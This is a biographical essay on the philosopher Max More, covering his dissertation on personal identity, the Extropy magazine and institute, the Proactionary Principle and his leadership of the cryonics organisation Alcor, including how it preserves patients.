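# Max More's career: Oxford, the Extropy Institute, Alcor and after

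## Oxford, cryonics and a doctorate on personal identity, 1984–1995

Max More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol in 1964, is a philosopher best known for his part in transhumanism and cryonics. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use science and technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death. It is more a family of positions than a single doctrine, and the early definition from 1990 that More quotes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* opens with the plural "philosophies of life". Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, as a graduate student in California, and from 2011 he ran the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a non-profit cryonics organisation in Scottsdale, Arizona. His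 1995 doctoral dissertation is about how much of a person can change, or stop, before that person is gone, a question that both transhumanism and cryonics raise.

### From Bristol to Los Angeles

Most of the record of More's early life comes from a 2012 profile in *Cryonics*, the magazine of Alcor, which had hired him a year earlier. The profile is friendly and relies on his own recollections. He first came across cryonics in the 1970s in *Timeslip*, a British children's television series, in a story that also featured a longevity drug and was set in 1990, then still in the future. He came across it again in a Robert Heinlein novel, and then in *Cosmic Trigger*, where Robert Anton Wilson writes about the cryopreservation of his murdered daughter's brain. More did badly at school until he began studying economics and politics. At Yeovil College in Somerset he rose from the bottom of his class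 to the top of the economics programme, and Oxford accepted him in 1984. According to his website, he attended St Anne's College and took his degree in philosophy, politics and economics in 1987.

More became a cryonicist as an undergraduate. He started reading *Cryonics* around 1984, and when Alcor, then in California, appealed for funds in late 1985, he sent a little money from his student bank account. Mike Darwin, then Alcor's president, wrote back and challenged him to sign up and to start a real cryonics organisation in England. More joined Alcor in 1986, at 22, and spent six weeks there training under Darwin and Jerry Leaf. He then went home with medications and some equipment and founded Mizar Limited, the forerunner of Alcor-UK. With two other English cryonicists, Garrett Smyth and Michael Price, he also published a small magazine called *Biostasis*.

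The University of Southern California was recruiting graduate students from England as More finished at Oxford. It gave him a Dean's Fellowship in philosophy in 1987, and he moved to Los Angeles. In 1990 he changed his surname from O'Connor to More. He completed his doctorate in 1995.

### Parfit's theory and the right kind of cause

The dissertation's full title is *The Diachronic Self: Identity, Continuity, Transformation*, "diachronic" meaning extended over time. More posted it on his blog in 2014 after an older link broke, so its chapters carry that date. In the abstract of *The Diachronic Self* (2014), More describes the work as a development of the theory in *Reasons and Persons*, by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. He accepts most of Parfit's account of what a person is but disagrees about what follows from it.

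Parfit's theory, psychological reductionism, holds that a person's survival over time consists in links between mental states and involves no further fact, such as the persistence of a soul. Connectedness is a direct link, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that leads to an act, or a belief or disposition that lasts. Parfit counts it as strong when a person has, over any day, at least half as many direct connections as nearly all actual people have over every day. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (More, 2014) sets out a criterion on which someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the past person.

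More's first chapter is about the phrase "the right kind of cause". On the narrow view, the cause must be the normal one, the continued existence of the brain. On the wide view it can be any reliable cause, and on the widest view it can be any cause. More divides the widest view into two interpretations, because "any cause" might be taken to include "no cause". On the extreme interpretation, likeness is enough and no causal link is needed. More defends what he calls the conservative interpretation, which requires some causal link between the earlier person and the later one, however roundabout or unlikely. That link must be necessary to explain why the later person exists and sufficient to explain why the two are alike.

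He separates the views with five invented cases.

| Case | Narrow | Wide | Widest, conservative (More's view) | Widest, extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeons move a brain into a cloned body | Same person | Same person | Same person | Same person |
| A booth scans and atomises a traveller in Los Angeles; another builds an exact copy in Tokyo | Different | Same person | Same person | Same person |
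| In 2330 a group reconstructs Francis Bacon by tracing causes back to him | Different | Different | Same person | Same person |
| Far-future beings make every possible person, and one matches Bacon | Different | Different | Different | Same person |
| A man exactly like Bacon appears by pure chance | Different | Different | Different | Same person, on the most radical version only |

More challenges the narrow view by asking what "normal" means. Good eyesight once required good natural eyes, but now it often comes from glasses. He asks whether transporter booths that didn't preserve identity while they were rare would start to do so if they became routine.

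More's argument then relies mainly on a case of Parfit's, in which a surgeon replaces a brain with exact replicas of its parts. In one version she replaces a hundredth of the brain at a time. In the other she removes the whole brain before inserting the replicas. The patient ends up with the same new brain both times, and More adds an anaesthetic so that the patient feels no difference either. It is hard to believe that the order of removals and insertions separates life from death. More then uses the case to argue that survival does not require a reliable process either. While the skull is empty, the surgeon might have a heart attack or decide that the patient is too wicked to bring back. If she does finish, the patient has survived, even though she might not have finished.

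More holds that the causal requirement for personal identity can be loosened but not dropped. Daniel Kolak and Raymond Martin had argued that people would go on believing in persons even if they discovered that a hidden process produced all the momentary stages of a life in order, and that no stage affected the next. More replies that such a world would contain no persons. Because the hidden process would have fixed everything already, an intention could never bring about an act, different experiences would leave the same memories, and choice, responsibility and reasoning would be mere appearances.

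More assumes reductionism from the start, so none of this should persuade anyone who believes in a soul. Someone who thinks he is his brain can also resist the surgeon case. He can agree that the patient with the new brain notices nothing and still deny that it is the same patient. More answers him with a reply borrowed from Parfit, that even if "I" names a brain, people could start using the word for a series of brains that carry on one psychology. He applies this to himself, distinguishing the person Max More from the "series-person" who currently has Max More's brain and body. The reply is neat, but it appeals only to people who already care more about the psychology than the brain.

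The liberal condition matters less for cryonics than one might expect. A brain that technicians cool, store and later repair is arguably still the same brain, so even a defender of the narrow view could count its owner as a survivor. The liberal condition matters if revival means scanning the brain and then building a new one or running the scan on a computer, and if the whole process depends on strangers deciding to go ahead.

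### When is a person dead?

The second chapter of More's dissertation came out in Alcor's magazine before he had his degree. In *The Terminus of the Self* (1994), More defends cryonicists' habit of calling the people in their care patients. He argues mainly against the philosopher Karen Gervais, who had proposed that a person dies when the neocortex, the part of the brain that supports conscious thought, is gone. More agrees with her that the death of a person differs from the death of a body, because a body can go on breathing after the person has been lost. But they disagree about what it means for the neocortex to be gone.

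More points out that "dead" has two senses. A car with a loose wire is dead, and so is one crushed at a scrapyard, but only the crushed car is beyond recovery. A stopped heart once meant an irreversible loss of function, until doctors learned to restart hearts. More argues that if death is irreversible, the limits of today's equipment cannot determine when it happens. In his view, a person is dead only when no physically possible technology could recover the information needed to rebuild the brain and restore its function.

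A patient's heart could stop and brain show no activity while the brain cells and their connections remained intact. If no doctor in 1994 could restart the heart or brain, the patient would be dead by the heartbeat criterion. By a criterion based on consciousness, the patient would be dead if the test is whether the neocortex works or doctors can make it work, but not if the test is whether the neocortex has been destroyed. By More's information-based criterion, the patient would be neither dead nor alive. More coins the word "deanimate" for this condition.

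If no one intervenes, a deanimate patient's brain decays over hours or days until the information in it is gone, and the patient is then dead by every test. If someone cools the patient in time, the patient remains deanimate but stable, a state More calls biostasis. If a future machine instead recorded the brain's full structure but destroyed the brain in the process, the patient would be dead by the test of neocortical destruction. For More, the person would persist as stored information, because a later team could build a working brain from the record.

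The abstract overstates the break here. In it, More dismisses "consciousness based conceptions" of death as incorrect, but in the chapter he accepts that death is the loss of the capacity for consciousness. He even accepts destruction of the neocortex as an adequate criterion "in 1994 and the near future". He denies that a person is dead merely because they have lost a function nobody can currently restore.

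More also makes a concession to ordinary practice. Doctors sometimes decide in advance not to resuscitate a patient, though they could. When that patient's heart stops, consciousness is lost permanently but not irreversibly, and More is willing to call the patient "permanently" dead though not "theoretically" dead. He thinks permanence may be the better standard for legally declaring death, since a declaration marks the point at which everyone else stops expecting the person back.

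Nobody can apply the information-based criterion at a bedside, because it depends on what the best possible technology could recover, and no one knows what that is. The criterion also does not show that cryonics works. More's examples assume that cooling preserves enough of the brain, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Connectedness, continuity and one's own future

Suppose a person keeps 70% of their traits over each decade, and the losses in each decade are independent. They would have 70% of their original traits after ten years, 49% after twenty, 34% after thirty, 24% after forty and about 17% after fifty. Connectedness between the person at 25 and the person at 75 is therefore low. But if the loss is spread evenly, they lose only about one part in ten thousand each day, far less than the half needed to break the chain under Parfit's threshold, so on his theory they remain one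 person throughout.

More doubts Parfit's threshold. He imagines someone who loses 40% of their characteristics every day and gains new ones. After four days about an eighth of the originals remain, yet no single day breaks Parfit's rule. In chapter 4 of *The Diachronic Self*, More (2014) replaces the rule with a vaguer one, under which the person continues as long as the changes stay within what that person can absorb without fragmenting. He declines to set a figure because the limit will differ from person to person.

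More gives continuity so much weight that he reaches opposite verdicts on two patients in the same state. He describes Jones, whom a car accident leaves unable to recognise anyone or hold a conversation, and Smith, whom a brain tumour brings to the same condition over several years. He concludes that Jones died in the accident and a new individual now lives in his body, while Smith is still alive because no month of her decline broke the continuity. More accepts that the verdicts differ because of how the patients reached that state, and many readers will think this counts against his view.

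Parfit found reductionism consoling because his own death seemed less bad to him once he stopped believing in a deep further fact about survival. He also thought it defensible to care less about one's distant future self as the psychological connections weaken. More (2014) resists both conclusions in chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self*. When biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, people learned what being alive consisted in, and nobody concluded that they had never really been alive. More thinks people should respond to reductionism about the self in the same way.

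More proposes a view he calls Transformationism, which holds that a person may reasonably care more about a later stage of their life than its degree of connectedness to the present would suggest. They may value their life as a whole, the later stage may be closer to the person they want to be, or they may have made self-transformation a goal in itself. More asks the reader to imagine two futures, decades away, that each preserve 40% of their present traits. In one they have shed what they disliked and gained abilities they wanted. In the other they have decayed into someone they would shudder to meet. Connectedness is the same in both, but almost anyone would sacrifice more for the first.

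The example shows that concern need not match connectedness, but it is less clear that it refutes Parfit. More admits that the position he argues against, that it is irrational to care more than in proportion to connectedness, may be stronger than the one Parfit held. They disagree about whether the benefits of a pattern of concern can justify it. Susan Wolf had argued that caring about whole lives makes lives go better. Parfit answered that if all our ordeals fell on Tuesdays, it might also be useful not to care what happens to us on future Tuesdays, but that this would still be irrational. More replies that indifference to Tuesdays cannot be sustained once someone points out that pain on a Tuesday hurts just as much, whereas someone who cares about their whole life need not deny any fact about connectedness. That seems right, but it shows only that such concern is permissible. More suspects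 that Parfit's attitude is itself irrational, but he does not argue for this because he says it would take a long detour through ethics.

### Memory, values and machines

Parfit had said little about which mental links count for most. More lists eight kinds (memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects) and puts memory at or near the bottom. If a timid man with no interest in politics woke up with Winston Churchill's memories of the war, he would still interpret them with his own character. Friends would be far more likely to see a man as the same person if he lost every specific memory but kept his values, projects and temperament than if he kept his memories and lost everything else. Values and projects rank highest because they shape the rest, including which desires people act on, which skills they learn and what they plan. More bases this ranking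 on imagined cases and reflection. He offers no measurements and says that he wants to avoid false precision.

More applies this ranking to technology. Raymond Martin had imagined a quick, painless operation that turns people into whoever they most want to be but removes memories of their past. Martin expected most people to accept, and concluded that they care more about being fulfilled than about continuing to exist. More thinks most of them would continue to exist, because he considers the loss of memories minor and believes nobody with firm values would choose an ideal self without those values. He grants that people with weak or scattered values might not survive the operation.

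More counts a device as part of a person if it is functionally integrated, a stricter standard than people use when they call a car or a computer part of them. The part and the rest of the person must depend on each other, and no one else's use of the part can get in the way. Physical attachment, conscious control and sensation are not required. People can't order their stomachs to stop digesting, for example, but their stomachs are still theirs. By this test, conjoined twins can share a heart, and an external device that exchanged encrypted signals with a brain could become as much a part of its user as an organ, if it were as closely integrated. New beliefs and desires must be integrated in a similar way. A belief becomes fully a person's own only after they have worked out what it implies and what it conflicts with.

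### Hughes's objection

James Hughes, a transhumanist who holds that the self is an illusion, thinks other transhumanists have avoided the consequences of this. In *The Illusiveness of Immortality* (2004), he argued that the longer people live, the more they will realise that there is no self. In *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, a chapter in a collection that More co-edited, Hughes (2013) argues that most transhumanists still assume a lasting essence while planning enhancements that would change every element of consciousness.

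This charge against More fails, and Hughes partly concedes this when he describes the dissertation as largely consistent with Parfit's rejection of essences. More starts from the premise that there is no self over and above the connections. For him, the lasting self is the chain of connections, which he thinks is real enough to have a future worth planning for. Hughes also conflates two of More's claims. He reports that, for More, identity survives as long as the changed person fulfils the earlier person's values. In the dissertation, the test of identity is whether the person can absorb the change. Values matter to that test because they make up so much of a person. Transformationism is a separate claim about what one may reasonably care about.

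The objection is stronger when technology can change the values themselves. Hughes expects people to experiment with their own desires and to become people they would not have wanted to be. More's account implies that they survive if the change is slow enough. But he also says that a person may reasonably not care about a future self whose values they find repulsive, so such survival could matter very little to them. His account also has a gap concerning copies. Hughes, drawing on the philosopher Susan Schneider, asks what happens to identity when several people are all continuous with one original. More discusses Robert Nozick's theory that the closest continuer is the original person, then sets the complications aside.

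Hughes's largest worry is that liberty and equality would not mean much without lasting individuals to hold rights and answer for what they did. More only hints at an answer in his dissertation. He suggests that responsibility for past acts and promises might depend on whether a person's values persist, even where identity has been lost, but says that pursuing the idea would take him too far from his topic.

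## Extropy magazine and the Extropy Institute, 1988–2006

More had been in Los Angeles for about a year when he and Tom Bell, another graduate student at the University of Southern California, published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988. Bell wrote as T.O. Morrow. They printed 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000), an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

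Bell had coined the word "extropy" that January while reading about entropy and information. Posting as T0Morrow in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997), he explained that he wanted a general word for a movement towards greater information, and that "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning. He did not claim to be the first to join "ex" to "tropy". *The Principles of Extropy*, a retrospective by Cordeiro, a former director of the Extropy Institute, lists earlier uses in a 1967 academic volume on cryogenics, a 1978 one on cybernetics and a 1983 *Star Trek* novel by Diane Duane.

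The libertarian magazine Reason credited More with coining the word "extropy" in *Extropy Institute Closes*. More has corrected this mistake more than once, including in two messages to the extropians' email list, *The current definition of "extropy"* (1996) and *DNA India* (2013). He did define the word, which the extropians used as the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. By 1996 he had removed the word "measure" from the definition because he meant extropy as a metaphor for what extropians valued, not as a quantity.

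### What the magazine printed

*Extropy* had run to 17 printed issues by 1996. Its subtitle was at first *Vaccine for Future Shock* and later *Journal of Transhumanist Thought* (Deku-shrub, *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, 2017). Judging by the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, the early issues were close to a student magazine. In issue 3 Bell wrote on "Love as a Contractual Relation" and More on "Love as a Sharing of Values". Issue 5 had More's "Deep Anarchy" and a joint piece called "Our Enemy, 'The State'".

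Later issues relied more on outside contributors with technical interests. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about "idea futures", a market for betting on disputed questions, and Hal Finney about protecting privacy with electronic cash. Ralph Merkle wrote about uploading minds to computers, and Nick Szabo about smart contracts. J. Storrs Hall contributed six articles, several of them on nanotechnology. According to Goertzel, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before November 1997, when More moved it to the web.

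### Did More found transhumanism?

Issue 6, published in 1990, was the first that More edited under his new name. It included his essay "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy" and the first version of his Extropian Principles. In a passage of the essay quoted in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), More defines transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. He shares humanism's respect for reason and science and the value it places on this life, but departs from it in expecting neuroscience, life extension, nanotechnology and "artificial ultraintelligence" to alter human nature. He also argued that such a philosophy could serve some of the functions of a religion without appealing to a higher power or faith.

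More later described the essay as the first to set out modern transhumanism as a distinct philosophy under that name. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the name as a chapter title in a 1957 book, defining it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". More replies that Huxley never developed the idea into a philosophical position, and that the later movement coined the term independently, years before Huxley's usage came to light. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, written around 2003, adds that people stay human in Huxley's account but become posthuman in More's. That contrast is too simple, since the FAQ also grants that Huxley alluded to a new species.

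Robert Ettinger, the American who popularised cryonics, had written of "transhumans" in *Man into Superman* (1972). The futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, used the word in a book chapter the same year and, by Natasha Vita-More's account, in his New York teaching as early as 1966. For FM-2030, transhumans were the earliest signs of a new kind of being, and many did not know they were transhuman. More's transhumanism required a conscious commitment. More must have known of FM-2030, because *Extropy* reviewed FM-2030's book on transhumans in issue 4.

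More therefore did not invent the word "transhumanism" or the hope it expresses, but he has a much stronger claim to have founded transhumanism as a self-described philosophy, with a definition and written principles. Much of the evidence comes from More and his institute, but Hughes, who had no wish to flatter him, also treats the extropians as the first organised transhumanists.

### The Extropian Principles

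Extropians follow the version of transhumanism set out in these Principles, which More kept revising and gave software-style version numbers. *Extropy Institute* (More, 1997), a statement about the institute, listed six principles, and version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists seven. Hughes dates version 3.0 to 2000, but its copyright line gives 1998. The table pairs each principle with its nearest successor.

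| 1997 | Version 3.0, 1998 |
| --- | --- |
| Boundless Improvement | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society |
| Self-Ownership | Self-Direction |
| (none) | Rational Thinking |

The political wording changed most. "Spontaneous order", a term associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, means order that arises from voluntary exchange without anyone directing it. More replaced it with "open society", the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, and wrote that extropians could pursue their goals under many social orders, though not under theocracies or authoritarian or totalitarian systems. He also replaced "self-ownership", a libertarian term for a person's property right in themselves, with "self-direction", under which he wrote about clear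 purposes, self-control and responsibility.

The principle of Rational Thinking gave a separate place to pancritical rationalism, which More had defended at the institute's first conference in 1994. The philosopher William Bartley developed this view from Popper's work. It holds that no belief has a final justification and that people should keep the beliefs that survive criticism. Its defenders answer the charge that rationalists take reason on faith by applying the same test to pancritical rationalism itself.

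### When the institute began, and how large it was

The Extropy Institute (ExI) was a non-profit educational organisation that grew out of the magazine. Its own accounts give three founding dates. The FAQ gives 1988, the year of the first issue, the closing letter, Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), gives 1990, and More's 1997 statement gives 1992. The 1992 date is the best supported, because More's statement is the earliest of the three accounts and Hughes gives the same year. The magazine's announcement of the institute's launch in issue 9 also supports 1992, since Hughes dates issue 7 to 1991. The 1990 date may refer to the essay and the first Principles, though nobody says so.

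The closing letter, Hughes and Cordeiro all name More and Bell as the institute's founders. *Reason* also names Vita-More, an artist married to More who succeeded him as the institute's president. *Strategic Philosopher*, on More's current website, credits him alone with founding the institute, but the note on the editors in More and Vita-More's collection calls him a co-founder, which fits the other accounts better.

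When the journalist Jim McClellan visited for the *Observer* in 1995, the institute's office was upstairs in More's flat in Marina del Rey, Los Angeles. The institute had about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people followed its email list, and More admitted that it was just scraping by (McClellan 1995, *The Tomorrow People*). In 1997 a year's membership cost $95, or $30 for students. At the full rate, 360 members would have brought in about $34,000 a year, before gifts and conference fees.

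The institute's email list, founded in 1991, mattered more than its office. Hughes writes that most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another extropian. When Goertzel joined in the mid-1990s, newcomers could read the list free for 30 days and then had to pay an annual fee. He knew of no other list that charged, and he admired the consistency. The institute later opened the list to everyone under the name extropy-chat.

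ExI also held five conferences, all in California.

| Conference | Keynote speaker | Also on the programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extro 1, Sunnyvale, 1994 | Hans Moravec, roboticist | A panel on avoiding dogma |
| Extro 2, Santa Monica, 1995 | Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | Life extension, patents, idea futures |
| Extro 3, San Jose, 1997 | Eric Drexler, nanotechnologist | A panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or abruptly |
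| Extro 4, Berkeley, 1999 | Max More | The biology of ageing, human cloning |
| Extro 5, San Jose, 2001 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Online privacy, superintelligence |

The conference programmes, preserved in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, are impressive for such a small organisation. More reported 165 attendees at the third conference. He had planned the fourth for August 1998, but it took place a year late. By October 2000 members were complaining that they got little for their dues. More (2000), in *ExI memberships*, replied that the institute had "extremely limited funds" and had not employed him for quite some time. By then he was working for a consulting firm. He offered a free year to dissatisfied members who had missed Extro 4, and he hoped that the institute would come to depend less on him.

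### Libertarians and the people left behind

Goertzel thought the extropians were distinctive for combining technological optimism with libertarian politics. The early magazine and More's interview with McClellan support this view. Asked about pollution, More proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air, arguing that anyone can pollute unowned resources. Hughes cites an early 2002 poll of list participants in which 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and another 15% chose alternatives that mostly favoured minimal government.

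The more serious charge is indifference to other people. In 1993 the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of advanced robots. Moravec answered that what people do doesn't matter, because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel concedes that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but he had heard similar things elsewhere. His friend Alexander Chislenko, who wrote for *Extropy*, once told him, only half joking, that people who couldn't pay for air should suffocate. When Goertzel suggested on the list that compassion might be an ethical universal, members replied with some abuse and some arguments in the style of Ayn Rand, then returned to their earlier discussion.

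More told McClellan that extropians were not elitists and that the benefits of technology would reach everyone in the long run. In version 3.0 he wrote that "the demand for freedom without responsibility is an adolescent's demand for license". The institute's later FAQ says an extropian might favour public funding of basic research or some kinds of regulation, but it rules out socialist, fascist and theocratic extropians. Its headings on the world's poor and on disabled people have no answers under them, but neither do those on the dangers of biotechnology and AI, so the omissions are weak evidence of indifference to either group.

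The libertarian label fits the founders' early writing and most of the members. Hughes acknowledges that the 1998 revision was more open to other views, but points out that More's recommended reading still leaned heavily towards free-market authors such as Hayek and David Friedman. By then, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom had organised the World Transhumanist Association, partly to include people with other politics. The charge of indifference is harder to sustain against More, because the most damaging quotation behind it is Moravec's. Even so, More gave McClellan little reason to expect the benefits to spread, and Goertzel's complaint that extropians rarely discussed how they would spread seems fair.

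### Hopes and fears about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, posted to the extropians' list as a teenager in the 1990s. At the time he wanted to hasten the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. In *Plan in Advance*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that venture capital or a single rich backer should fund any serious effort to bring it about, because any other arrangement risked becoming a cult. In *The Plan to Singularity* he proposed an institution for the purpose, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July 2000. Its plan was for a private team to build a "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could rewrite its own code to become smarter.

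In June 2001 the Singularity Institute was a sponsor of Extro 5, where Yudkowsky joined a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described its work since 2000 as studying the impact of advanced AI. Bostrom took part in a panel at Extro 4 and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about the danger of advanced AI.

Others from this circle remained enthusiasts. Kurzweil, who sat on ExI's council of advisers, called his Extro 5 keynote "The Singularity Is Near" and reused the title for his 2005 book. Goertzel, who let his free month on the list lapse, has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI. Many extropians also expected radical change soon. In a 2002 poll of extropians that Hughes cites, the average year given for the next radical upheaval was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event.

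The list was one influence among several. Along with the conferences, it gave these people a place to discuss superintelligence as a practical matter, years before most AI researchers did. But Goertzel traces the Singularity Institute to a separate list that Yudkowsky ran. Deku-shrub names Yudkowsky among the magazine's authors, though the table of contents for issues 2 to 17 lists nothing under his name.

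### The Proactionary Principle

In October 2003 President George W. Bush's bioethics council published *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which it expressed wariness about human enhancement. ExI's last large project, the Vital Progress Summit, was a reply to its opponents. This online debate, held from 15 to 29 February 2004, covered the report and activists' use of the precautionary principle against biotechnology. The keynote contributors included Kurzweil, Minsky and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. More's *The Proactionary Principle* came out of these discussions. It proposes judging new technology by what would be lost by restricting it as well as by the risk of allowing it.

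More's main target was the version of the precautionary principle in the Wingspread Declaration. Under it, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. More objected that this assumes the worst about new technology and treats restrictions as harmless. He also thought it distracts from natural dangers such as infection and hunger. He put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, and asked regulators to:

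- deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones
- treat natural and technological risks alike
- count the benefits lost by giving up a technology
- restrict an activity only if the harm is both probable and severe, and then in proportion

Genetically modified crops were one of his main examples. Suppose a company wants to sell a maize that makes its own insecticide, and early laboratory work suggests, but does not establish, that the pollen harms butterflies. Under the Wingspread wording, this is enough to justify precautions, and a regulator could reasonably keep the maize off the market until the company shows that it is safe. Under More's principle, the objectors must make the case against the maize, and the regulator would also count the sprays it replaces and the harvests lost without it. The maize would probably go on sale on the same early evidence. If the harm turned out to be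 likely and serious, the remedy might be a strip of ordinary maize around each field.

More makes his case easier by also attacking an unattributed version of the precautionary principle that would forbid anything not proved harmless. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which he quotes, is much milder, covering only serious or irreversible damage and calling for cost-effective measures. His own rules for ranking risks can also conflict. He gives priority to irreversible harms over passing ones, but also to immediate threats over distant ones and to more certain threats over less certain ones. A harm that is uncertain, distant and permanent ranks high under the first rule and low under the other two, and this is the kind of harm that most worries defenders of precaution.

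By November 2005 More had revised the principle and was halfway through writing a book centred on it, he told the list (More, 2005). More (2006) also argued against the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted people to relinquish some work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. At least one prominent reader, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, adapted the principle on his blog, The Technium, and credited More.

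### Closing the doors

ExI had scheduled a second summit for winter 2005 and was planning a sixth Extro conference, but its closing letter lists neither among its achievements. On 3 May 2006, *Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006) announced that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute. The board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed". The institute's strategic plan put the Proactionary Principle first among the ideas worth carrying forward, and the website was to become a library of transhumanism.

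The letter does not mention money, but Cordeiro, who sat on the board that made the decision, later gave "little financial support" as a reason, along with being ahead of the times. That fits what More had been saying since 1995. A libertarian blogger reported in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) that ExI had declared victory, and put the word "victory" in quotation marks.

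The most useful outside account is Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006), by an advocate who already supported life extension when ExI's forums drew him into the life extension community. He thought the institute had effectively finished a few years earlier, when it became clear that it would not try to expand as the Foresight Nanotech Institute had. But he agreed that it had largely achieved its original goals, since radical life extension had moved from small discussion groups to the evening news, and he could connect ExI to almost everyone of note in the field. A writer for *Reason*, who drove a car with the number plate EXTROPY, judged the institute's influence by its enemies, citing the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

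Both writers were sympathetic, and neither could show how much of the change ExI caused. Still, it is plausible that the board was right about the ideas and that the institute was also short of money. The email list continued after the institute closed, and More was still posting there in 2013.

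## Business consulting and the leadership of Alcor, 2000–2020

By 2000 More was working for ManyWorlds Consulting. That December he signed an email to the extropians' list as both president of the Extropy Institute and "Senior Content Architect" at ManyWorlds. He later listed modest experience of managing non-profits and more than a decade of studying business among the things he had brought to Alcor. The Proactionary Principle also dates from these years, and he used it again at Alcor.

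In the email, *Identity, copies, and survival* (More, 2000), he also addressed the problem of copies that his dissertation had set aside. If someone copied More exactly, the two later versions of him would be different individuals. They couldn't both be identical to the original, because they would then be identical to each other. More accepted that in this logical sense he would no longer exist. He didn't think this mattered, because each of the two would continue his psychology as well as he would have alone.

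He found it harder to say whether one copy's survival would make up for the other's death. He answered that it is a matter of degree, and that the more recent the backup, the more comfortable he would be. He saw dying and leaving behind a copy that was 95% like him as no different from coming out of cryonic storage with 95% fidelity. On this view, an imperfect cryopreservation can still save most of a person.

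### Taking over at Alcor

Alcor's board announced in December 2010 that More, then 46, would become chief executive on 1 January 2011. Fight Aging!'s *Alcor Hires Max More as CEO* quotes director Tim Shavers praising More's quarter-century of commitment to the field. The blogger was also pleased, but repeated his earlier remark that Alcor needed "a more professional, business-oriented hand on the wheel" to grow.

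When More joined Alcor in 1986, he was its 67th member and it had six patients in storage. At the end of 2010 it had 932 members, and in March 2011 it took in its 104th patient, the first whose cryopreservation More oversaw. Alcor's chief executives since 1972 had stayed an average of 2.6 years, and More's last six predecessors had averaged less than two, based on dates listed in Cryonics.

In his first update in Cryonics magazine (2011), More reported that the phone system had just failed, that he was unhappy with the database's security, and that staff had not fully written up most of the recent cases. A large majority of members had arranged less money than Alcor's current minimum. In the next issue he added that only one person, Hugh Hixon, fully understood the custom-built equipment that Alcor used to replace a patient's blood, so nobody could take over if Hixon fell ill.

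### How Alcor preserves a patient

Members can choose to have Alcor store the whole body or only the head. The head-only option, called "neuro", is based on the hope that future medicine could supply a new body. The steps below are for a neuro patient, and most of the detail comes from *Cryopreservation of Kim Suozzi*, a 2014 case report in Cryonics magazine.

1. When a member is close to death, a team stands by with drugs, an ice bath and a machine that compresses the chest. The team may not begin its procedures until a medical professional pronounces legal death.
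2. The team then puts the patient in the ice bath and starts the machine, which keeps blood moving while the body cools. It injects drugs, including propofol to lower the brain's metabolism and streptokinase to dissolve clots.
3. In the operating room, surgeons drill two small holes in the skull, through which they can watch the brain and place sensors that detect cracking. Once the patient is below about 20°C, they expose the carotid arteries and remove the head.
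4. A pump washes out the blood with a cold solution, then gradually introduces a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. The aim is to reach the concentration at which tissue vitrifies, meaning that it hardens like glass on cooling instead of forming ice crystals, which can tear it.
5. Nitrogen gas cools the head to −110°C. Cooling then slows down, to limit fractures, and after about four days the temperature nears −196°C.
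6. Staff move the head to a large vacuum flask of liquid nitrogen, where it stays.

To join Alcor in 2011, a person paid a $240 application fee, signed a set of contracts and arranged the money for the procedure, usually through life insurance. The minimum was $80,000 for a neuro patient and $200,000 for a whole body, and members also paid dues. According to an abridged New York Times article in Malay Mail (2015), about a third of the $80,000 pays for medical staff to be on call, and another third goes into a trust for the patient's future revival. Income from the trust also pays for the liquid nitrogen. More admitted that nobody could accurately estimate the cost of revival, so the minimum was partly a guess.

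### Kim Suozzi

Kim Suozzi was 21 and about to finish college when doctors found glioblastoma, an incurable brain tumour, in March 2011. She had planned to pay for cryonics with life insurance, but no insurer would cover her after the diagnosis, so in August 2012 she asked for donations on Reddit. According to Alcor's *Case Summary* of her cryopreservation, about 200 people contributed. Alcor made a special arrangement for her, partly because she agreed to move to Scottsdale. She entered a hospice there in January 2013 and stopped eating and drinking to die before the tumour destroyed more of her brain.

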